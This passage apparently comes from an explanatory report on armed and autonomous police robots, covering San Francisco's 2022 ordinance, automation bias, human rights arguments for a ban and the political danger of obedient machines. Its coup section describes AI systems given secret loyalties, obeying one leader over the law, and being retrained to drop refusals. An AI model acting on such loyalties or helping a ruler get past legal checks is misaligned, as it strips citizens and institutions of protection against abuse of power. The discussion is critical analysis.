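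On November 29 the city's Board of Supervisors tightened the new wording and passed it by 8 votes to 3. The text, preserved in San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), let police use a robot to kill only when loss of life was imminent and officers could not subdue the threat by other means. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorize it. The rule was stricter than anything Dallas had in 2016, but officers did not have to try other force or de-escalation first if they evaluated those options and decided they would fail.

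The San Francisco police wanted the option of sending a robot with an explosive charge to break into a building or to incapacitate or disorient an armed person. They said they had no plans to put guns on robots. They had a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver explosives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill* (2022). William Scott, the police chief, called it a last resort for a time when mass violence was becoming more common, and Mayor London Breed supported him. State law required the police to seek the board's approval for such equipment, and the board could grant it only if there was no reasonable alternative, though Connie Chan, a supervisor who voted yes, said the law required the board to approve the equipment's use.

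Opponents did not trust the limits. EFF warned that police equipment tends to spread from extreme cases to everyday ones and that courts had often failed to enforce the "imminent" standard. The city's public defender wrote that San Francisco would become an outlier. After a public backlash, police in neighboring Oakland had just dropped a similar plan involving a bomb-disposal device that normally fires pressurized water but can also fire shotgun shells. Mission Local reports that 44 local organizations signed EFF's letter and that the three supervisors who had voted no spoke at a rally at City Hall. Gordon Mar, who had voted yes, wrote that he regretted his vote and did not think making state violence "more remote, distanced, & less human" was progress.

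On December 6, at a second vote that is usually a formality, Aaron Peskin, another supervisor who had voted yes, proposed replacing the rule with a single sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The board agreed, again by 8 to 3, after five supervisors changed sides. Matt Dorsey and Rafael Mandelman, two of the three who did not, complained that nothing had changed since the first vote. The robots and the police's reasons were indeed the same, and the main difference was public attention. The board then passed the whole equipment policy unanimously and gave it final approval on December 13, with only Dorsey against. It also sent the question of lethal robots back to a committee, and Fortune (2022) noted that the board could still allow them later in limited cases.

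It has not done so. The sentence remains in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 on June 30, 2026, to approve continued use of the equipment (*Resolution No. 390-26*, 2026). Drones have a separate policy. In October 2026 the police commission voted 5 to 1 for a new version that would require a warrant to look into a home, but that version still needed the board's approval (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*).

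The ban on ground robots covers only deadly force, and the section on robots does not mention gas or other less-lethal weapons. In its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the San Francisco Police Department classed the explosive charge as "intermediate" force, which would move up a category only if it killed or seriously injured someone. Under that classification, police could argue that a charge they meant only to stun a person was not a deadly force option.

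The November rule included much of what the lawyers recommend. It required senior approval and an imminent threat, preferred milder means, and covered only remote-controlled robots. Human control did not satisfy the opponents, who objected to police killing people from a distance and doubted that police would keep to the limits. Getting approval could also take too long. A siege like the one in Dallas gives a chief hours to decide, but a mass shooting, which Scott gave as his reason, could be over before anyone reached one of the three officials. Letting a sergeant decide would be faster but would remove the senior approval meant to reassure the public.

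### When the operator only agrees

Requiring a human decision helps only if the person is able to make one. In Dallas, the operator drove the robot himself, and police had been talking to Johnson for hours before the explosion. Suppose instead that software on a drone picks out a man in a crowded school corridor, draws a red box around him, labels him armed and gives an operator three seconds to confirm. The operator has not seen what happened before the box appeared. Stanley points out that someone acting remotely lacks the all-round view and the other senses of a person on the scene, and a poor signal can make this worse. The operator may also be unable to find out why the software chose this man. Joh notes that even someone with access to a program's source code may not be able to tell how it reached a decision, so having a human "in the loop" may mean little.

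This drone is nominally remote-operated because a person approves every use of force, but in practice it is close to autonomous. The operator may still take the blame if the man was holding a phone rather than a weapon.

Better software could make the operator less careful. If the software is right 99 times in 100, an operator who approves everything is right just as often, and he soon learns that checking almost never changes the answer. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine "automation bias". His job is to catch the one mistake, but on his screen it may look just like the other cases. Giving him more machines to watch makes the problem worse.

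The supervisor's lock that Isaacs and colleagues propose would add a second person to the decision. They acknowledge that sharing the decision could make each person feel less responsible for it, though it might also lead to calmer judgment, and they want more research. How much the supervisor helps depends largely on what he knows. He is likely to make the same mistake if he is only watching the same video with the same red box. If he is also listening to officers at the scene and to emergency calls from inside the building, he may know that the man in the corridor is a plainclothes officer.

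A human decision is most useful in slow incidents such as sieges, where the operator has time to ask questions. In fast ones, police have to choose between accepting some delay and letting the approval become a formality. Rules could reduce that risk by requiring operators to select the target themselves and robots to hold fire if the operator does not respond. Police could also test whether operators check before approving by including false alarms in their training, much as airports show baggage screeners images of weapons that are not in the bags.

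## The human rights case for a ban

Human rights lawyers and campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to use force on a person would break existing human rights law, and they want a new treaty to ban it. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, brought the argument to the United Nations in 2013, when he was its independent expert on unlawful killings by states. He asked governments to halt work on such machines until they had agreed on rules. By 2016 he had concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in policing. He thought the reasons for concern were even stronger there than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public.

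Heyns accepted automation as a way to extend what a person can do, provided that person kept "meaningful human control". Campaigners use this phrase to mean, roughly, that someone who understands the system decides when, where and against whom it uses force. Common Dreams (2014) reports that he also questioned whether remote-controlled weapons should be accepted as readily in policing as in war.

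Campaigners base their case for a ban on the right to life, human dignity and the freedom to protest. Better software could resolve much of their concern about the right to life and protest, but they claim that no software could ever resolve their concern about dignity.

### Judging one person at a time

Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), a police killing is arbitrary unless it was necessary, proportionate and a last resort. An officer must meet all three conditions for the particular person in front of him, which Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls a duty to "individuate" force. A robot that fires at anyone who fits the profile "adult carrying a rifle in a school" might nearly always pick out attackers, but on this view it would still have failed to judge each person individually.

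To judge whether force is necessary, the robot would have to work out what someone intends. Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine can see a weapon but doubts that it could interpret tone of voice, facial expression and body language, which officers can read partly because they are human themselves. People may also behave differently around a robot. A man who does not know what he is supposed to do might freeze or run, and the software might classify this as a threat. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) adds that people could not negotiate with a fully autonomous robot or signal that they were giving up, so an encounter that an officer could have ended peacefully might escalate.

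Under the UN principles, officers should also normally identify themselves, warn a person before firing and give him time to respond, and governments should train officers in persuasion and mediation. In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of robots that could "talk down" an armed man, restrain people or take prisoners.

Most of this argument depends on what machines can do, and Human Rights Watch is not entirely consistent about whether their limits are permanent. The summary of its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) suggests that machines may never match people at some of these tasks, but a later chapter says only that they might misread a threat "at least at this point". The organization also reasons that a system without emotions could not predict people's emotions. This seems doubtful, because an officer who has never had a panic attack can learn to recognize one, and software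 might learn from examples too. Machines can also hold a conversation far better than they could in 2014, but trials would be needed to find out whether a man with a knife would listen to one.

Campaigners can argue for a ban without proving that machines will always fail. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. Amnesty likewise puts the burden of proof on governments that want such weapons. No police force has publicly shown that a machine can make these judgments reliably, so this standard supports a ban for now. It would not support a permanent one if the evidence changed. Human Rights Watch also argues that states should act before the harm is certain, but such caution itself does harm if officers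 go on killing people whom a machine would not have killed.

### A police robot without anger or prejudice

Some people hope that robots would remove racism and anger from policing. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Asaro (2016) tests this hope on an imaginary police robot controlled by a computer. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, agrees with supporters that a robot has no life to defend and so could use serious force only to protect someone else. But he argues that a robot that could predict how a fight would unfold could often step between the people or take hold of the weapon. The law would then require it to do that instead of hurting anyone, so lawful violence by robots might be quite rare. This argument is persuasive when the attacker is a man with a hammer but less so when he is a gunman across a parking lot, though Asaro also imagines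 robots that could block bullets.

The designers would also have to choose which rules to program. Asaro complains that US rules on police force vary from place to place and fall short of the UN principles, so a robot that followed them perfectly would still be dangerous. Heyns had found the problem in other countries as well, and in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* urged states to bring their laws on police force into line with international standards.

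Someone also has to define what counts as a threat. In 1991, a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. At the officers' trial, experts analyzed the video frame by frame and treated a movement of King's ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Asaro asks whether a designer should teach a robot to read gestures as those experts did or as the public would. Objects are just as difficult to interpret, since a cane or an oxygen tank could be a weapon but almost never is one. Behavior can also mislead. Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot after the man failed to follow spoken orders.

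Racial bias can enter through the hardware. Some automatic soap dispensers do not respond to dark skin because it reflects less of the infrared light they use to detect a hand. Bias can also enter through the data. A program that never receives a person's race can often infer it from their neighborhood and other details.

Asaro then supposes that engineers have solved all of these problems. If police use past crime reports and arrests to decide where to send the robot, it will spend more time in Black neighborhoods that officers already patrol heavily. It will stop more people there, which will lead to more arrests and seem to justify sending more robots. A robot that treated everyone it met the same way would still use force on more Black people, because it would meet more of them.

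This is a good answer to anyone who expects robots to end racist policing, but a weaker reason to ban autonomous force in particular, because a city can use the same statistics to send human officers and unarmed robots to the same streets. It could also change where it sends its robots without changing who decides when to use force.

Asaro concludes that engineers should refuse to design robots that use violence against people, partly because of a moral objection that better engineering would not remove. He argues that a robot that calculates from a man's features how likely he is to attack treats him as an object, without accounting for his reasons for acting. A speed camera doesn't account for a driver's reasons either, but a driver who was rushing a woman in labor to the hospital can explain himself afterward, which a man killed by a robot cannot do.

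### Would a perfect machine still be wrong?

Human Rights Watch bases this moral objection on human dignity. It argues that every person has a worth that others must respect. The person who decides to kill should therefore understand what a life is and what its loss means, which a machine does not. Heyns wrote in 2013 that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for the lives lost, because "machines lack morality and mortality".

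Human Rights Watch says the objection would stand even if the machine made no mistakes, because it concerns how the decision to kill is made. Programmers describe possible targets in data long before any particular person is in danger, so when the robot fires, nobody is considering the person it kills. The organization quotes Heyns's complaint that software reduces its targets to zeros and ones and makes their deaths indistinguishable.

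Human Rights Watch also says that machines lack the compassion that often stops people from killing. This is largely a prediction about how robots would behave, and designers might answer it by programming them to hold back more than officers do. The remaining objection to a perfect machine would be that people are wronged when they are killed by something that cannot understand what it is doing.

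Some writers rely on this claim because they expect the technology to improve. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, accepts that autonomous weapons may become able to follow the rules of war, but argues that human dignity requires people to make the decisions when important values conflict. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to put dignity first, warning that an objection based only on machines' inability to tell civilians from fighters will no longer hold once machines can do so.

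The main difficulty with the argument from dignity is that the person at risk might prefer the robot. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers wrongly shoot three in every thousand people they find holding a phone in the dark, and that a robot would wrongly shoot one. Someone in that position would have good reason to prefer the robot. Concern for dignity also applies to the two additional people whom officers would shoot.

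Another problem for the dignity argument is that bullets and bombs do not understand the value of life either. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews critics of the argument, including the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. She concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, so she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

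Defenders of the argument can reply that the officer, not the bullet, decides to kill, and the officer knows what death is. The people who build and deploy an autonomous robot also know this, but none of them has decided that the particular person it kills should die. This already happens in war, where an artillery crew is allowed to shell a trench without knowing who is in it, but police are never allowed to use force that way. The dignity argument is therefore stronger against police robots than against military ones, even though most of the debate about it has concerned war.

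The man with the phone is harder to answer. Human Rights Watch would say that the process matters as well as the result. Many people, for example, would want a human judge even if a computer program convicted fewer innocent people. But a judge has time to think, and an officer who fires within half a second can hardly reflect on the worth of a life. Heyns himself was defending a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". The dignity argument is therefore strongest in a siege, where a person has hours to decide, and weakest in a sudden mass shooting, where supporters most want autonomy.

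The weight given to dignity should probably depend on how many lives autonomous robots would save. A society could reasonably insist on a human decision if the robots would save very few people, but if they would save many, it would have to justify that principle to the families of those who died as a result.

Supporters of the dignity argument could also disagree about a machine that came to understand death. If understanding is what matters, such a machine might be allowed to decide. Human Rights Watch would probably still object, since it stresses that machines are not living beings. Asaro, whom it quotes, says we grasp life's value because we have known loss and will die ourselves.

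### Pleading with a machine, and protesting in front of one

Due process normally means that people can hear the state's reasons and answer them before it acts against them. The police cannot hold a hearing in the street, but a suspect can ask an officer what he has done, explain himself or beg the officer not to shoot. Campaigners fear that he could do none of this with a robot, but that limit is largely technical. A robot that understood speech could give the reasons for its actions and take the reply into account, and it might recognize a surrender sooner than a frightened officer would.

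Crowds would be much harder for an autonomous robot to judge. Human Rights Watch notes that a march can block traffic and involve some pushing without being violent. Protesters may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point. They may also be defending themselves against counter-demonstrators, and violence by a few does not entitle police to treat everyone else as violent. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, recommended that officers stay personally in control of any release of force, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. They also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee said that police at an assembly must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force.

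Robots might discourage protest without hurting anyone. Human Rights Watch quotes Asaro's argument that fear of the police is often enough to keep people at home, and that a tyrant could use the threat of automated violence to the same effect. It adds that a robot's cameras could deter protesters, because police could use the recordings to identify them or their relatives.

No police force is known to have used autonomous weapons on a crowd, so there is no direct evidence of how large this effect would be. Some of it would not depend on autonomy. A farmer who has seen a police drone drop tear gas may stay away from the next march even though a person was flying it.

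The protest argument depends on present technical limits when it concerns mistakes, but not when it concerns deliberate repression. In principle, a perfect machine would remove the danger to peaceful protesters, who might fear it less than a line of nervous officers if they believed it was perfect. But they could not inspect its software, and the government could change its instructions the night before a march. Even accurate software would reassure them only if they also trusted whoever gave it orders.

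### Tear gas, shocks and a debate about war

All of these critics object to more than killing. Amnesty wants a ban on less-lethal as well as lethal autonomous weapons, a position it had already put to the UN Human Rights Council (Amnesty International, 2014). Human Rights Watch's 2025 proposal would prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people, whether lethal or not. Asaro wants engineers to reject violent force by robots as well as lethal force. Heyns (2017) suggested dropping "lethal" from the usual name for these weapons, partly so that the name would cover police machines. He had also warned that officers might trust the label "less lethal" and fail to ask whether they were using too much force.

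The arguments for a ban do not all apply equally well to less-lethal weapons. A robot that fires an electric shock device must still judge whether force is necessary, and tear gas may frighten protesters away as effectively as guns. But the claim that only a being who understands death should decide to kill applies weakly to a weapon that rarely kills. Campaigners can reply that pain and injury also violate a person's dignity, and Asaro points out that money cannot undo them. Still, a robot that shocked fewer people than officers do would be harder to reject on grounds of dignity than a robot that shot people. A ban on less-lethal autonomous force would rule out the machines that many supporters of these robots find easiest to defend.

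Diplomats have paid little attention to such weapons because their talks have mostly concerned war. Amnesty complained in 2015 that the treaty they were meeting under does not apply to riots or isolated violence. Legal reviews of new military weapons do not always cover police equipment either. Tear gas is illegal as a weapon of war but often lawful in policing, so reviewing a tear-gas robot under the law of war would not settle whether police could lawfully use it. Companies were already selling to this market. Amnesty's examples included RiotBot, a remote-controlled Spanish robot that its maker advertised for riots and prisons and showed with launchers for pepper-filled balls.

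In *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, Blanchard argues that there is a more basic problem than the choice of treaty. He thinks the debate is stuck in a "killing paradigm", which treats death as the standard harm and measures every other harm against it. That may suit a battlefield, but police mostly use force to make people obey, usually without killing them. He names Heyns as a notable exception and calls for more research on what else autonomous force could threaten, such as freedom from domination.

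Political philosophers often describe people as dominated when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if he never does. Suppose armed robots stood at every corner of a city, and one official could order them to clear any street without anyone being able to stop him. The people living there would depend on his goodwill even if the robots never fired and there were no victims under the killing paradigm.

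## The political case against: a ruler who no longer needs soldiers or police

The political case against armed robots mainly concerns machines that work perfectly. Supporters value robots because they don't tire or panic, and because a police chief could change every machine's orders overnight. A ruler who wanted to crush a peaceful opposition would value them for the same reasons. At present he needs thousands of soldiers and police, some of whom may refuse. If he had enough obedient machines, he would not need their agreement.

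### Why rulers depend on other people

The 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern many. He reasoned that the governed always have more physical force than their governors, so every government depends on opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he still had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

A ruler depends on soldiers and police because his orders have to pass through many people. He tells a minister, the minister tells commanders, and the commanders tell the men with the weapons. Anyone along the way can refuse, stall, warn the victims or shoot over their heads, so the ruler has to pay these people, promote them and give them reasons to obey. Their power to refuse can restrain him even if they never use it, because he might not give an order that he expects to fail. It would take historical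 evidence to show how often soldiers and police refuse, but the argument requires only that rulers sometimes have to worry about it.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt saw early that machines might end this dependence. In a passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she argued that no government had ever relied on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man with a button destroy anyone he liked. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she cited a forecast that such robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". This has not happened more than half a century later, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting dates.

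The economics writer Noah Smith based a similar warning on cost in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014; a version appeared in Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*). He argued that guns are cheap and easy to learn, so for centuries military success has depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support. Once robot armies cost less than infantry, a small elite could ignore public opinion and keep power indefinitely. He compared such a country to an oil state, whose government gets its money from oil and has less need of its people.

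The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, was concerned about robots' obedience. He thought they would follow military rules without fear or hatred, so they would not have committed a massacre like the one by US soldiers at My Lai in Vietnam. But they would follow cruel rules just as reliably, and a dictator who had them would never need to fear that his soldiers would turn on him. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a magazine essay from the same year, Harari (2018) wrote that people should fear AI because it will probably always obey its masters.

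Cheap robots would make it harder for citizens to fight the government, and obedient robots would remove the restraint a government faces from its own forces. Obedience matters more for internal security. Most protesters are unarmed and could not defeat a police force anyway, so their best hope in a crackdown is often that the police will not carry it out.

In Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), Smith wrote that his prediction had been vindicated by the war in Ukraine, where drones now cause most daily casualties. But he added that people still pilot the drones and that a shortage of skilled operators limits how many can fly at once. The war therefore supports his claim that drones would dominate the battlefield, but not yet the claim that matters most to the political argument, that a ruler could fight without needing many people.

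### How a coup could work without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in much more detail how this could happen. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Its main concern is that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that have a singular loyalty, which means they put obedience to one person or a small group ahead of the law.

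They don't expect this to happen by default, since there would be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But they give several reasons why it might happen anyway. Even leaders with no plan to seize power would want loyal systems for everyday purposes, and they already have the authority to push for them. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when laws, orders and ethics conflict, or when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. And in a crisis, governments may buy machines quickly and check them less.

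They illustrate this with three scenarios. In one, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions, but managers object that this would hurt productivity, so it refuses only illegal ones. The system could later help prepare a coup in ways the law does not forbid, such as hiding a secret loyalty in the company's next models.

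In another scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but never make clear which comes first, and in some situations the robots obey illegal orders. In the last, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but judges let him continue.

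The military scenario is the easiest to transfer to policing. Suppose an interior minister bought riot robots after a month of looting, under a contract that required them to obey both the minister and the law. Nobody signing it would need to be planning a coup. The possible conflict between those two duties would matter only years later, when a minister ordered the robots to clear a square full of people protesting a stolen election and said that a court had approved the order.

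A ruler would not have to automate all of his forces. Davidson and colleagues point out that small groups have often carried out coups. In 1967, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers staged the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such groups succeed because the rest of the army stays out of it, perhaps because other units fear bloodshed, think the coup has already succeeded or do not know what is happening. In Gabon in the 1960s, about 150 soldiers overthrew the president, but French troops restored him within days. A few hundred robots might therefore be enough to seize a capital if other forces did not intervene.

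Holding a country is harder than seizing its capital. A new ruler would have to police many towns for years, and workers could strike. Davidson and colleagues answer that AI could replace the strikers too, and eventually even the people who had helped the ruler take power. That would require automating much of the economy as well as the police.

They also describe ways to take power without first putting loyal machines in the army. A president with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take over some military robots and disable the others. The head of a company with a huge robot workforce might secretly build small drones and use them against officials.

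These are scenarios, and Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would attempt them. Human soldiers have not reliably prevented coups. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, many of them carried out by soldiers. In a country where generals regularly overthrow elected governments, machines that truly put the law first might make coups rarer. The argument is more worrying for established democracies, where coups are rare partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

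### Fewer people to ask

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises the same worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He argues that autocrats today are limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and those people often refuse to be as cruel as the ruler wants. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, controlled by powerful AI, that could suppress dissent by following every citizen around. He also worries that democracies' safeguards against using the army at home could fail if a government needed only a handful of people to run the machines. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would control them.

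Amodei wants governments to adopt autonomous weapons cautiously, with oversight that might come from outside the executive. He does not propose a ban, and he thinks democracies may need such weapons to defend themselves against autocracies. His company supplies AI to US defense and intelligence agencies.

His concern about the number of people also applies to remote-operated robots. Suppose a city replaces 1,000 riot officers with 1,000 robots, and each operator handles 20 of them and approves every use of force. The city then needs only 50 people. A mayor could probably find 50 loyal operators much more easily than 1,000 loyal officers, and could put them in a building where no protester could talk to them. So requiring a human decision would preserve some of the old restraint, but how much would depend on how many people made the decisions and who chose them.

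### Twenty human units and twenty copies

Using machines that are copies of one another can make it more likely that every unit obeys an order. In a hypothetical example, a ruler orders 20 units to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the units instead run copies of a single AI model that has a 20% chance of refusing, and the copies receive the same order and information, they will all make the same decision. The chance that all 20 obey is then 80%.

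This comparison may overstate how strong a check human units are, because a ruler can often manage without some of his forces. On average, four of the 20 human units would refuse, leaving him with 16. The strength of the check depends on how many refusals it would take to stop the crackdown.

| Refusals needed to stop the crackdown | Chance that independent human units stop it | Chance that identical copies stop it |
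|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 20% |

Human units protect the crowd far better than the copies do if a few refusals are enough to stop the ruler. If half the force has to refuse, independent human units almost never stop the ruler, while the copies still have a 20% chance because they all refuse together.

Human refusals are not independent, however. A company that sees the next one lower its rifles may do the same, and commanders may change sides when they think others will. A few brave officers can sometimes start a refusal that reaches the whole force. This makes mass refusal much more likely than the 0.3% in the table. Obedience can spread too, so the chance that every unit fires is also higher than 1.2%. Real forces probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

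The ruler is also more likely to learn in advance what the copies will do. He may not find out whether human units will obey until they face the crowd. With copies, he could secretly test one model on a simulated protest and then have its developers train it to obey, which might remove the 20% chance of refusal before he gave the real order. Davidson and colleagues note that coup plotters have to work out who would support them, and that someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would do so would take much less risk. A test might still mislead the ruler if the model behaved differently when facing a real crowd.

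### Machines still need people

One objection is that a robot that decides for itself when to fire still needs people to charge, repair and load it and send it to the right street. In the same book that warned about dictators with robots, Harari wrote that armed forces needed 30 people to operate each drone and at least 80 more to analyze what it recorded. On those figures, drones would make a ruler depend on more people. Mechanics can go on strike or damage the machines, and programmers can refuse to install an update.

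Those numbers are for large military aircraft, though, and small police drones need far fewer people. Campus Guardian Angel already keeps its school drones in boxes on the wall, ready to launch. Support staff are also less likely than riot police to refuse orders. A technician who replaces batteries in a warehouse does not have to look at the people a robot will hurt. He may not know which robot will go to a protest, and he may not feel responsible for what it does there.

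A ruler might also use the robots to threaten the people who maintain them. This could work against a few technicians who refused, but it would be risky against all of them, because the robots he used would need maintenance too. To stop depending on technicians, he would need machines that could repair and supply one another, and probably machines to run the factories that made their parts. Davidson and colleagues describe AI that could do all of this.

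Until then, a ruler with robots would still depend on other people, though less than before. A strike by mechanics might stop a long occupation, but it would come too late to stop a massacre that lasted an afternoon.

### Would surveillance make the robots unnecessary?

Another objection is that modern rulers may have little need to shoot anyone. A government that can read people's messages might arrest the organizers before a march, and one that controls the news can stop others from hearing about it. In his 2018 essay, Harari wrote that surveillance let surprisingly few Israeli soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank. Amodei thinks powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government and shape people's opinions through years of personal conversation. He thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country. If so, banning armed robots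 would leave much of the danger in place.

Recent events in Iran suggest that force still matters. The government installed cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women went on breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the government still needed people willing to shoot. It found them, which weakens the case for relying on human refusal. Its use of foreign militias also suggests why a ruler might want robots, which would have no relatives among the protesters.

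Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI also leaves a ruler uncertain about what people really believe. A system that labels people as threats must have a threshold. If officials set it low, they arrest many innocent people and make new enemies, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Suppose a program is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Harari describes such a mistake from 2017, when Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian laborer because software had mistranslated his "Good morning!" on Facebook as "Hurt them".

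They argue that better technology cannot remove this trade-off, but it could make it much less severe. A program that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms per million people. The other problems they raise are harder for engineers to solve. People who know that the government is watching pretend to be loyal and switch to code words. Local officials adjust the numbers to please their superiors. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. The officials were using the system for their own purposes, which made its data less useful to Beijing for tracking public health.

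Robots would not fix this ignorance and might make it worse. A ruler learns that he is asking too much when his soldiers start to grumble, but robots would carry out the order without complaint, and he would learn nothing about public opinion from them. He might go on making mistakes until the economy faltered or his own party turned against him.

But the ruler can use robots against a crowd without knowing what people secretly think. Protesters in a square have already shown what they think, and a ruler willing to hurt everyone there does not need to identify the leaders. Poor information makes it harder for him to prevent opposition, but it does less to protect people already in the street.

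### Citizens with machines of their own

Small drones are cheap, so citizens could buy them too. They could film the police, jam the government's robots or, in the worst case, attack them. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people to learn how surveillance works and to get better digital tools over time, even if the state has the advantage at first.

Amodei doubts that this would be enough. He thinks only AI of similar power could match a government's drones in number and quality, and ordinary people would not have it. Rival states might balance one another and still repress their own populations. His reply is most convincing for the very advanced AI he has in mind. With today's drones, a determined group could do real damage, although a government can control imports and radio frequencies and buy far more drones.

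Even if citizens could match the government, fighting it would be a poor substitute for soldiers refusing to fire. Such a refusal can end a crisis with few deaths, but a battle between rebel drones and government drones could become a civil war. The fighting would also give the government a better excuse to arm more robots, since supporters of armed robots already argue that police need them against attackers who use drones.

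### How much intelligence a ruler would need

Parts of the political case require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledged at the time. These include replacing a whole army and civil service, running an economy through a general strike and secretly building a robot force. Amodei's drones that follow every citizen would also require such AI. In January 2026 he wrote that fully autonomous weapons were coming but had not arrived, and that most drones used in Ukraine were not fully autonomous.

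Other parts of repression require only cheap drones that obey. A ruler with a few trusted operators could already use remote-operated ones to drop gas on a crowd or frighten people away from a square. Making them autonomous might not take much more intelligence if he did not care whom they hurt. A lawful police robot has to work out whether a person is dangerous and whether milder force would stop them, but a drone enforcing a dictator's curfew could attack anything warm that moved in the street after nine o'clock, including a nurse on her way home.

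Machines good enough for repression could be available well before machines good enough for lawful policing. If police forces wait until software can judge whether force is necessary and proportionate, they will avoid many wrongful shootings, but a ruler who ignores those legal limits has no reason to wait. He might not even need to buy new machines, because police could acquire drones for patrols and emergencies under strict rules, and a later government could add weapons and change the software.

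## Would machines use force less often and more accurately than officers?

Whether armed robots would reduce harm depends on how well they judge situations and how often police use them. Even if the robots judged every situation correctly, a police force could end up using more force than before by sending them to calls that officers used to handle by talking. Robots that sometimes get it wrong could still hurt fewer people overall if police rarely used them. Most of the evidence about judgment comes from software tests, and most of the evidence about frequency comes from how police used earlier equipment such as the Taser.

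To use force lawfully, a robot would have to detect whether a person has a weapon, work out what they intend to do with it, notice if they surrender, and consider the risk to bystanders. Only weapon detection has been used much outside the laboratory.

### Seeing a weapon

American schools are the main testing ground for AI that searches camera footage for weapons or fights. About a quarter of US school districts use it, according to a May 2026 survey cited in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

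One evening in October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos outside the school after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which searches images from 7,000 school cameras in the county, mistook the bag for a gun. The Baltimore Banner reports that the company's human monitors checked the image and passed it on as a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed it and canceled the alert, but the principal did not know this and told the school's police officer, who called the county police. County officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found the bag in his pocket. Omnilert's spokesperson said the image still looked like a gun to most people, but Allen, who also saw it, said it looked like a bag of chips.

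One group of people checking the software's alert repeated its mistake, and a second group caught it. A robot that could act on the first alert would not have waited for the second group. In December 2025, an alert from another company's system, ZeroEyes, sent police to a Florida middle school over a student in camouflage who was carrying a clarinet. WKMG News 6 obtained a police report, cited in *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), that says he held it like a shouldered rifle. ZeroEyes also has people review its alerts. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Chad Marlow of the ACLU says that a reviewer who believes seconds matter will err on the side of calling the object a weapon.

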